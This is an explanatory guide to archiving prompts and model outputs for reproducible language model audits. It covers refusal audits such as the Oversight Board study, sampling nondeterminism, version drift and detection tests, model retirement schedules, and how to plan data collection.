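# Archiving prompts and language model outputs as open datasets for reproducible audits

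## What an archive of prompts and outputs is for

An audit of a language model is a systematic test of its behaviour. The auditor sends the model a set of questions, saves and judges the answers, and reports the findings to others. An archive is the published collection of those questions and answers, with enough detail about the test for others to check the auditor's conclusions or reuse the material. Companies that host language models change them often and eventually withdraw them, and the saved answers may then be the only evidence of how a model behaved.

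### A small audit and its parts

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of three chatbots most often refuses to answer questions about elections. She writes twenty questions, asks each chatbot every question five times, and counts the refusals among the 300 responses. The text she sends is the *prompt*, and the text she gets back is the *output*. Many requests also include a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions for how the model should behave.

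She repeats each question because the same prompt can produce different outputs. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in Kaplanski's *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026). The model picks each next token partly at random, and the *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. For this reason, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on methods for auditing chatbots around elections, recommends at least two repetitions of every prompt.

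The auditor runs the 300 questions through a *harness*, a program that sends the prompts, collects the outputs and scores them. The harness reaches each model through an *endpoint*, the network address and model name that programs use to access the model from its provider. The name may refer to a *snapshot*, a dated or numbered version that the provider says it will keep unchanged until it withdraws it, or to whatever version the provider is running at the time. The *scorer*, which labels each output "refusal" or "answer", can be a person, a list of telltale phrases or a second language model.

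Each of these parts can change the result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test because the harnesses differed. Scoring errors can be subtler. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, the scoring sometimes marked an answer as a refusal when the model had only said it did not know the person. Some of those answers may be true, in which case an auditor who counts them all as censorship will overstate the censorship of obscure politicians.

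The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a real audit of the same design. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models with seven prompt templates in March 2026. The templates included requests for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The Board filled in each template with four leaders or institutions from each of ten jurisdictions and sent every prompt to each model five times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 13,524 returned a usable response. The models refused 14% of flyer and limerick requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places that punish criticism of the authorities.

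Those two percentages depend on thousands of small decisions. The Board counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal, along with a balanced answer to a prompt that had demanded yes or no. A reader who would classify such responses differently needs the *item-level records*, which contain the saved prompt, the model's answer, the test conditions and any score for each response. Every test run generates these records, but according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard them after computing the averages.

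The Board reports different refusal rates for the same models in its text and in a table, and the averages alone can't explain why. In the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyer and limerick requests, but in the table, which covers Taiwan, it refused 25% of them. GPT-5.2's refusal rate across the permissive jurisdictions is 23% in the text but about 31% when calculated from the table. The text and table agree to the nearest percentage point if six of the ten model names are in the wrong rows. That is probably what happened, but it is a guess based on arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash received at most 40 of these requests about Taiwan, so anyone with the records could count its refusals in a few minutes.

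### Three ways to check an audit

That recount would be a *reanalysis*, recomputing an audit's results from its saved outputs. A *rerun* means sending the same prompts again and collecting new outputs. In a *new study*, researchers investigate the same question with their own prompts. The three expose different errors and require different things from the archive.

| Check | Errors it can expose | What it needs from the archive |
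|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Miscounts, wrong labels, a poor scoring rule, faulty statistics | Every output in full, matched to its prompt, model and label; the scoring rule |
| Rerun | Results that hung on chance, unreported settings, faults in the harness, a change in the model | Exact prompts and system prompt, settings, endpoint and snapshot names, harness code; the old outputs for comparison |
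| New study | Findings that depend on one wording or one choice of questions | The old prompts, the reasons for choosing them, the definition of what the auditor counted |

Reanalysis usually takes the least work, and it can change a study's findings as well as its numbers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, used a filter that flagged 67 answers to one group of prompts as refusals because they contained certain phrases. Hand-coding confirmed 63. The other four were substantial answers to prompts about North Koreans, with the phrase somewhere in the middle. Dropping them moved the ratio computed from these refusals only from 2.25 to 2.15, but it also removed the only flagged answers from Gemma 3 and Mistral, one each, so every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1. Reading flagged answers reveals only false alarms, while refusals that a filter missed are among the unflagged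 answers, which is a reason to archive everything and not just the interesting cases.

A larger example comes from SpeechMap, a project that tests which contentious texts models will write on request. Its team replaced the model that scores the answers and ran the new scorer over 569,000 saved responses from 269 models, without having to prompt those models again. About 5% of the labels changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, and the share of requests that models fulfilled completely went from 63.8% to 63.6%. The share changed more for some individual models, rising by 10.6 percentage points for one small Microsoft model and falling by 8.0 for one Google model. Readers can therefore trust the overall figure much more than a model's exact rank.

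Reanalysis cannot correct faults in how the data were collected. If the auditor chose a lopsided set of questions, or the harness cut off long answers, even a perfect reanalysis will reproduce the mistake.

A rerun also tests the collection, but only if the materials are complete enough to run. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run. None reproduced fully, two did so in part, and three apparently not at all. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a more successful rerun of test tasks from HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford University. Most scores matched the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure.

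When a rerun disagrees with the original, the cause is often unclear. The difference may be due to chance. If a model refuses a certain question 30% of the time, independently on each try, five tries will contain no refusals in about 17% of cases and three or more in about 16%, so two careful auditors could form opposite impressions of an unchanged model. The model may also have changed between the two runs, or the original auditor may have made a mistake. Saved outputs let the checker first rule out a counting error and then compare the old answers directly with the new ones, which is impossible if only the old percentage was saved.

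A new study tests the finding more rigorously and relies less on the archive. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also examines political refusals, but it uses different prompts and compares Chinese and American developers. One set of 144 prompts tests whether a model still refuses a request when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Another part tests whether refusals depend more on a request's potential for collective action than on the direction of the political opinion. That bears on the Oversight Board's results, since the Board found more refusals for protest flyers than for limericks. If the pattern holds across different prompts, it is unlikely to be an accident of the Board's phrasing. If it does not, the disagreement is hard to interpret, because the models, dates and definitions of refusal may all differ. Neither outcome would show whether the Board counted its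 own answers correctly.

Researchers often describe all of this as reproducing or replicating a result, but they use the words inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible when an independent group gets it with the original author's materials, and replicable when the group gets it with materials it built itself. The US National Academies' definition of reproducibility, which *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) quotes, is "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". A rerun collects new data, so it fits the ACM's definition but does not fit the Academies' well. Angermeir and colleagues dropped the distinction and used both words for what they did. It helps to know which check supports a claim that a result "reproduced", because the success rates can differ. In the social and behavioural sciences, *Automated reproducibility assessments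 in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that reanalysis recovered the published result more often from a study's original data than from data collected in a later replication.

### Kinds of dataset

Most audits that compare models or subjects need prompts that the auditor has written. The Board's limerick template changes only the names of a target and a place, so a difference in refusals between Thailand and Chile has few explanations besides the subject. However, these prompts are less realistic than ones collected from users. Such a dataset contains no information about how often people ask for limericks about the King of Thailand, and the Board states that its study does not simulate people's experience with chatbot apps.

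An auditor needs a collection of real users' conversations to make claims about ordinary use, such as how often people meet a refusal or what they were asking when they did. These collections are awkward for comparing models because people choose their own chatbot and questions, and mostly ask once. The conversations also contain personal details. To compare models on real questions, an auditor can put the same questions to several systems under the same conditions. Real-POCQi, a dataset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, does this with 620 real medical queries from the point of care. Physicians in the matching specialty compared the answers of four AI systems without knowing which system had written which.

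A prompt set without answers can't be used to check earlier findings, even if its publisher calls it an audit dataset. Other people can run the prompts on current models, but once a provider has withdrawn a model, nobody can recover its missing answers. Some releases include answers to only some of their prompts. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look sensitive, has a corpus of about 80,000 prompts. The copy on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page has the raw answers of 26 models to 150 prompts from each of two sets. Its labels come from a simple phrase rule, but a user who distrusts the rule can grade the raw answers again.

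### A short history

In an early large-scale release, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) and published all the raw prompts and outputs. The project took more than 17 million queries, about 19,500 GPU hours and $38,001 in fees for commercial models. Few readers could have afforded to repeat it, but anyone could download the outputs and examine them.

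*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023) argues that researchers should publish the result for every test question. Its leading example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin, a gap that was not visible in the overall score. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues had fully reported their evaluation results, and it names HELM as proof that sharing is feasible.

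Burnell and colleagues attributed the lack of shared data to incentives. Researchers got little credit for cleaning and documenting results, and many feared that others would find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next paper. The group proposed that journals and funders require researchers to share the data, and that each set of results get a permanent identifier so that its authors receive credit when other people use it.

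Shared repositories for such records arrived in 2026. Every Eval Ever launched in February, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*. OpenEval appeared the same year, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's Measurement Data Bank was also online that year.

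## Why the same prompt stops giving the same answer, and how to test for a change

A rerun can differ from the archived answers by chance, or because the provider has changed its software, its hidden instructions or the model itself. When such changes alter the answers a named model or endpoint gives over time, the result is called *version drift*, whether or not the provider announces them. To interpret a rerun, the auditor needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary and how to detect drift beyond that variation.

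### Random sampling

Before it produces a token, a language model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next token.

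Suppose an answer can begin with only two tokens, "Here" with a logit of 2 and "Sorry" with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, "Here" has a probability of 73% and "Sorry" 27%. A temperature of 0.5 makes that 88% and 12%, and a temperature of 2 makes it 62% and 38%. The logits can't be divided by a temperature of 0, so at that setting the software takes the token with the highest logit. One draw can decide the whole answer, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. An answer that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal.

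The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. If the probabilities are also identical each time, a fixed seed gives identical text. But the probabilities vary between runs, so a fixed seed and a temperature of 0 are not enough to make a result reproducible. Researchers commonly assume that they are, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

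### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits come from very long sums, which the software can split up in more than one way.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of additions changes on a working server. The server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on traffic. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can handle whole sums. When it is small, the software may split one sum across several cores and then add up the partial totals. The same prompt then gets slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. The server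 is deterministic, since an identical set of requests would produce identical answers, but each user controls only her own request.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The company then repeated the test with *batch-invariant* versions of the model's basic operations, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

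Thinking Machines Lab disputed the common explanation that the order of additions varies because of how the GPU schedules parallel threads. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. Thinking Machines Lab argued that the operations a model uses to generate text do not depend on which core finishes first, and repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times without any difference in the result.

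Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of one reasoning model, based on DeepSeek-R1, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or nearly three of the contest's 30 questions. An ordinary chat model's accuracy varied by only 1.71 points. Reasoning models write much longer texts, in which the two most likely next tokens often have almost equal probabilities. A rounding error therefore has more chances to change a token, and each change can affect more of the text that follows. In one pair of diverging answers, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point.

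Those figures are for BF16, a 16-bit number format that many people use to run models. In the 32-bit format FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy did not vary on the same contest. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. Otherwise, they recommend doing several runs at a higher temperature and reporting error bars.

Batch-invariant operations also work, but they slow the server down. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 61.5% longer. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the speed of the other requests in the batch by 56%, and it proposes checking the fast answer afterwards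 and redoing it where necessary. An auditor who runs a few thousand prompts on her own machine can accept such delays, but a company with millions of users has less reason to. Even a batch-invariant server can give different results after a change of GPU or software version.

### Changes to the service

A provider can change how it runs a model without altering what the model learned. It may *quantise* the model, storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer digits so that it needs fewer computing resources. It may also add a hidden statistical watermark to the text, or implement the temperature setting incorrectly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that only two of nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models disclosed any optimisation that could alter the answers.

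Faults can change a model's answers just as deliberate changes can. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An audit from those weeks would contain a mix of normal and degraded answers, all under the same model name.

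A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight while the weights stay the same. This happened three times in 2025 to the version of Grok on the social network X. Each incident was attributed to a rogue employee or a bad update.

Weights change when a developer trains a model further or replaces it. An undated model name usually points to one snapshot, and the provider can switch it to another. This led Chen, Zaharia and Zou to study ChatGPT's changing behaviour in 2023. Even a specific name can lead to a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model about twice the size. Together AI recorded this in its public changelog, but an auditor who didn't read it could have archived the new model's answers under the old model's name.

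### Withdrawal

Eventually the provider switches the model off. The schedule OpenAI published in November 2026 ends access to the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. The o3 snapshot of April 2025 ends the same day, and two GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, only three months ahead, and the schedule lists no reason. OpenAI's earlier list, *Deprecations*, had set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 snapshots and for o1 and o3-mini. Many audits from 2023 to 2025 used those models, and a 2026 self-audit found that ten of its fifteen models were no longer available.

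The same model can be retired from different places on different dates. GPT-4o left the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026 but remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who had audited the app could still test a model of that name through the API, but without the app's system prompt and other features. Cloud companies may also set their own retirement dates. An AI-written answer on a support forum run by Microsoft (2026) said that Microsoft's cloud would retire the August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot on 5 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's date. This is weak evidence for the exact day, so an auditor who needs the extra weeks should check it.

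OpenAI also provides a machine-readable shutdown date for some models, so a harness can warn its user. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its public shutdown. Stored materials can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects to end on 30 November 2026, and an auditor who kept her prompts only there would lose them.

### What snapshots, seeds and local copies remove

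Auditors commonly guard against changes in a model's answers by requesting a dated snapshot, fixing the seed, or downloading an *open-weight* model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and running it on their own hardware.

| Cause of a different answer | Pinned snapshot | Fixed seed | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Remains | Removed, if the probabilities are identical | Removed with a fixed seed or temperature 0, if the probabilities are identical |
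| Rounding and batch size | Remains | Remains | Removed by batch-invariant operations on the same hardware and software; nearly removed by FP32 |
| New serving software or compression | May remain | Remains | Removed, if the auditor keeps the same software and number format |
| New system prompt | May remain, if the provider adds hidden instructions | Remains | Removed |
| New weights | Removed, if the provider keeps its promise | Remains | Removed |
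| Withdrawal | Remains | Remains | Removed, as long as the auditor keeps a copy and a machine that can run it |

A seed helps less than a model snapshot or a local copy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but has no effect on the numerical differences between servers. A snapshot is useful mainly because it fixes the weights, but the user has to trust the provider to keep them fixed. Only a local copy lets the auditor control every cause of changed answers, and she still has to record her hardware and software to benefit from it.

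### How open a model must be

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude from problems like these, in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, that closed models are unsuitable for most research about how language models behave. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their argument concerns findings that should hold beyond the particular test, such as a finding that the same model will behave similarly next month.

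Researchers who study closed language models face three problems. The *versioning problem* is that past outputs are evidence about a model only if the same name still refers to the same system. The *credit assignment problem* is that a commercial chatbot combines a language model with other components, such as filters, web search and a system prompt. If it refuses to write a protest flyer, the refusal may come from a filter, and a researcher would then be wrong to attribute it to the model's training. The *information restriction problem* is that the output text doesn't include the probabilities of other possible answers. For example, to test whether a model understands that a camper can make a pillow by stuffing a sweater with leaves but not with water, a researcher would want to compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", but a closed model returns only the word it picked.

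Whether a closed model is enough depends on the claim. It is enough for what Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a task or has caused a harm, and for producing solutions that anyone can check, such as mathematical proofs. Evaluating a closed model's general behaviour requires solving the versioning problem first, and comparing it with other models also requires solving credit assignment. Explaining its behaviour from outputs involves both problems, and studying its internal workings is impossible. Open weights are enough for evaluation and comparison, but explaining a model's behaviour may also require its training data or code.

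The argument applies less strongly to many audits than to other research on language models. Michaelov and colleagues exempt research on how deployed systems affect people. The Oversight Board wanted to know which political requests commercial models refuse, and testing an open model in a laboratory would have answered a different question. A user who can't get her flyer written is equally affected whether a filter or the weights caused the refusal. Credit assignment becomes a problem only if the auditor tries to explain the refusal. The versioning problem does apply to these audits, but auditors can address it by limiting their conclusions to the dates of the test. The saved answers can still support those conclusions after the model is gone.

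Open weights don't solve every problem either, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge. The test questions may have been in the training data, or they may measure the wrong thing. Measurements of companies that host open-weight models cheaply show that the hosted models often differ from the published weights and change without notice. This is the weakest part of Michaelov and colleagues' case, because they advise researchers without powerful computers to use these services and write that doing so resolves the versioning problem. Auditors can prevent such changes by running a saved copy, but for the largest models this takes hardware that most of them don't have.

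### Log probability tracking

An auditor who depends on somebody else's server can at least test whether it has changed. Repeating a long benchmark every day is one way to do this, but it gets expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs one token of output per request.

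The test uses *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. A log probability of −0.50 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, and −1.20 to about 30%. Some endpoints return these values for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They are much more informative than the token itself, and the random draw doesn't affect them. They do fluctuate slightly from one request to the next because of batching and differences in hardware, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The method therefore compares averages:

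1. The auditor sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and saves the log probabilities that come back. She repeats this N times to get a reference group.
2. Later she sends the same request another N times.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list but appears in others, she fills the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
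4. For each token she calculates the mean log probability in the old group and in the new group.
5. She takes the absolute difference between the two means for each token and averages these differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic S.
6. She mixes all 2N responses together, splits them at random into two groups of N and calculates S again. After many such shuffles, the share of shuffled values at least as large as the real S is the p-value. If it is below a threshold she chose in advance, such as 0.05, she concludes that the endpoint has changed.

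Suppose the responses contain only two tokens. In the old group their mean log probabilities are −0.50 and −1.20, and in the new group they are −0.56 and −1.08. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.12, so S = (0.06 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.09. The shuffles then show whether 0.09 is unusually large for this endpoint. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.09 or more, the p-value is 0.012 and the auditor has good evidence of a change. If 300 do, the p-value is 0.3, and normal fluctuation would explain the difference.

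Even the one-letter prompt "x" could reveal a change in how a model handles politics or mathematics. Further training and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities a little for almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made the versions by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise, with changes ranging from barely perceptible to drastic. They compared the method with two others by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a comparison of the original with an altered model than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions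 scored 0.878, and model equality testing, which compares whole answers, scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

The difference in cost is beyond doubt, but log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the questions). Log probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas the algebra test needed a sixteenth and model equality testing needed half.

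Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Because they could not confirm whether an endpoint had really changed, they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The 0.09 shift in the example would not have counted. They still found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

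Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. That partly reflects the sample, because 152 of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. Adjusted for monitoring time, those companies' endpoints still changed more often, about 1.1 times per year compared with about 0.3 for those of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The lower rate is based on only three changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a hosted model is stable just because its weights are public.

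The method's main weakness is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded to a test request supplied them. Access can also become more expensive without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

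### Tests that need only the answers

Model equality testing works with ordinary text. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as one endpoint at two different times, and measure how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. They prefer to measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character when tokens aren't available. The distance between the groups is the average similarity within the first group, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If old answers match one another at 30 positions on average, new answers match one another at 32, and an old answer matches a new one at 25, the distance is 30 + 32 − 50 = 12. If the model hasn't changed, the distance should be close to zero, and a permutation test shows how far from zero it can get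 by chance.

With about 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compression or watermarking. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial Llama endpoints with Meta's published weights in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave significantly different answers. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were as far from the published model as a different company's model would be. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, for instance, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

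Despite its poor benchmark score, this test is useful for archives because an auditor can run it years later on outputs saved for another purpose, provided that the archive has several answers to each prompt and the exact settings. The Oversight Board's design would provide five answers to every prompt. Log probability tracking needs a reference group from the time of the original audit, and nobody can collect one afterwards.

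B3IT, the border-input method of Chauvin and colleagues, is inexpensive and needs only the model's text output. A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, a model gives the same first token every time to most short prompts, and a slight change in its weights doesn't alter that token. But if two tokens are tied, rounding errors determine which one the model gives, so both appear in repeated answers. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, leaving only one of them. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become very easy to detect with a border input and almost undetectable with an ordinary prompt.

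To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. She picks five and sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears. For each later check, she sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the tokens with the record. One prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all begin with the same one a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening with all five prompts at once is about one in a thousand.

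Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on the same benchmark as log probability tracking, but with altered versions of nine open models and a wider range of changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. They also found that model equality testing does better at temperature 0 than at its usual temperature of 1, but reaching an AUC of 0.88 cost $67 a year, and at B3IT's price its AUC was only 0.61. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and the sizes of the changes differ.

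Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs at 131 endpoints and found at least one at 78% of them, compared with the 23% that returned log probabilities in the earlier survey. The method fails when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the first token is then hidden. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of these, Together AI replaced the Mistral model, which the company's changelog confirms.

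Border inputs exist partly because servers are not deterministic. If providers adopted batch-invariant software, most of the ties would probably disappear, but changes would be easier to detect, because a different answer to the same prompt at temperature 0 would mean the server had changed in some way.

### From a detected change to a changed finding

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a new system prompt and a move to different GPUs can all shift the same log probabilities. In the field study by Chauvin and colleagues, one endpoint at the provider Chutes began to return different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights herself to check whether the endpoint matches them, but she still won't know what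 the provider did. For a closed model, she usually has to rely on the provider's changelog or an emailed reply.

A detected change is also poor evidence that the audited behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between endpoints with the difference in the endpoints' scores on a programming test. The two were only moderately correlated, with the distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the score differences (R² = 0.392). In one case, both versions of a model failed almost every task, but the distance between them was large because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. A chatbot could similarly change the style of all its answers and still refuse exactly the same requests.

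A test with a short prompt can also miss a change. A provider might add a filter that blocks only questions about elections, or send requests on certain topics to a different model. The prompt "x" would still produce the same log probabilities, even if the refusal rate doubled. An auditor who finds no change with a short prompt has ruled out most changes to the weights, but not a change that affects only the prompts she cares about.

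To test for that, she has to send the original prompts again and compare the behaviour itself. She can adapt model equality testing by replacing text similarity with label similarity. *AgentProv* (2026) does something like this for AI agents, the programs that let a model use software tools, by comparing how often an agent chooses each tool. If an agent chose web search in 70% of trials and a database in 30%, and later chose each in 50%, the distance is the sum of the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

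The calculation is even simpler for a refusal audit. Suppose the archive contains 30 refusals in 100 independent answers and a rerun under the same settings produces 45 in 100. If the auditor repeatedly shuffles the 200 labels between the two runs, a gap of at least 15 will appear in about 4% of shuffles, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. She should score both sets of answers with the same scorer, since a new scorer could create the gap without any change in the model. If the gap remains, she has evidence that the behaviour changed, but she still doesn't know whether the weights, a filter or the system prompt caused the change.

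## Planning the collection and recording each call

A later comparison like that works only if the first auditor saved enough information. Anyone can rescore saved answers, but a later auditor can't recover a missing timestamp or collect more answers from a model that has been switched off. The first auditor therefore makes most of her decisions before the first real call. She fixes the question and the scoring rule, freezes the prompts, chooses how to access the models, decides how many times to repeat each prompt, and runs a pilot. Then she collects the answers within a short period and saves each response before any program cleans it.

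### The question and the scoring rule

An audit needs a question specific enough to answer, such as "What share of these 400 election questions does each model refuse?" rather than "Do chatbots handle elections badly?" The question also determines which prompts are worth sending. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. An audit of requests for voting advice could be a good test of political neutrality, but it would cover little of the help that voters usually ask for.

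The auditor should write the scoring rule before she sees the answers, because otherwise she may adjust it to fit them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested what six models told American voters. Before grading, the team wrote a full reference answer to each ordinary voter question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law, and checked it against official sources. A model got the top grade only for a complete answer. It got the second grade if the main point was right but a voter who relied on the answer could miss a deadline or have her ballot rejected.

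The strictness of that rule affects the headline figure. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions fell short of the top grade, but only 12% were outdated or wrong. The rest of that 29% were incomplete or unclear. Readers who accept correct but incomplete answers will prefer the 12% figure, which they can find because the grades were kept separate.

### Freezing the prompts

To freeze the prompts, the auditor gives each one an identifier, stores the finished texts in a file and stops editing it. A checksum of the file, a short string that changes if the file does, lets others confirm they have the same version.

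An archive needs the prompts themselves as well as the program that generates them. Batzner and colleagues reran a product-matching test from HELM with the original recipe and got different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. The two runs had no questions in common, so nobody could compare their scores.

*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) builds prompts from a fixed bank of 12 to 18 reasoning tasks. A program adds components to each task, such as an irrelevant number or a tempting shortcut, and saves the task's identifier, the chosen components and the finished prompt. A reviewer can then check whether an added sentence accidentally changed the correct answer.

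Li also fixes the number of calls in advance and keeps a record of every one. This prevents the common distortion of reporting failures without the number of attempts. Someone who keeps inventing prompts until a model fails will eventually find a striking example, but three failures in 90 attempts is a very different finding from three in 9,000. If the auditor discovers a faulty prompt halfway through the collection, she should leave it in the file, mark the fault and openly exclude the prompt from the analysis.

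### API or app

Most auditors use an *API*, the interface programs use to send requests to a model, so that a harness can make thousands of calls and log every reply. The public mostly uses apps and websites, which may change the same model's answers by adding a system prompt, filters, search results, the user's location or memories of earlier chats. An API request may include none of these unless the auditor supplies them.

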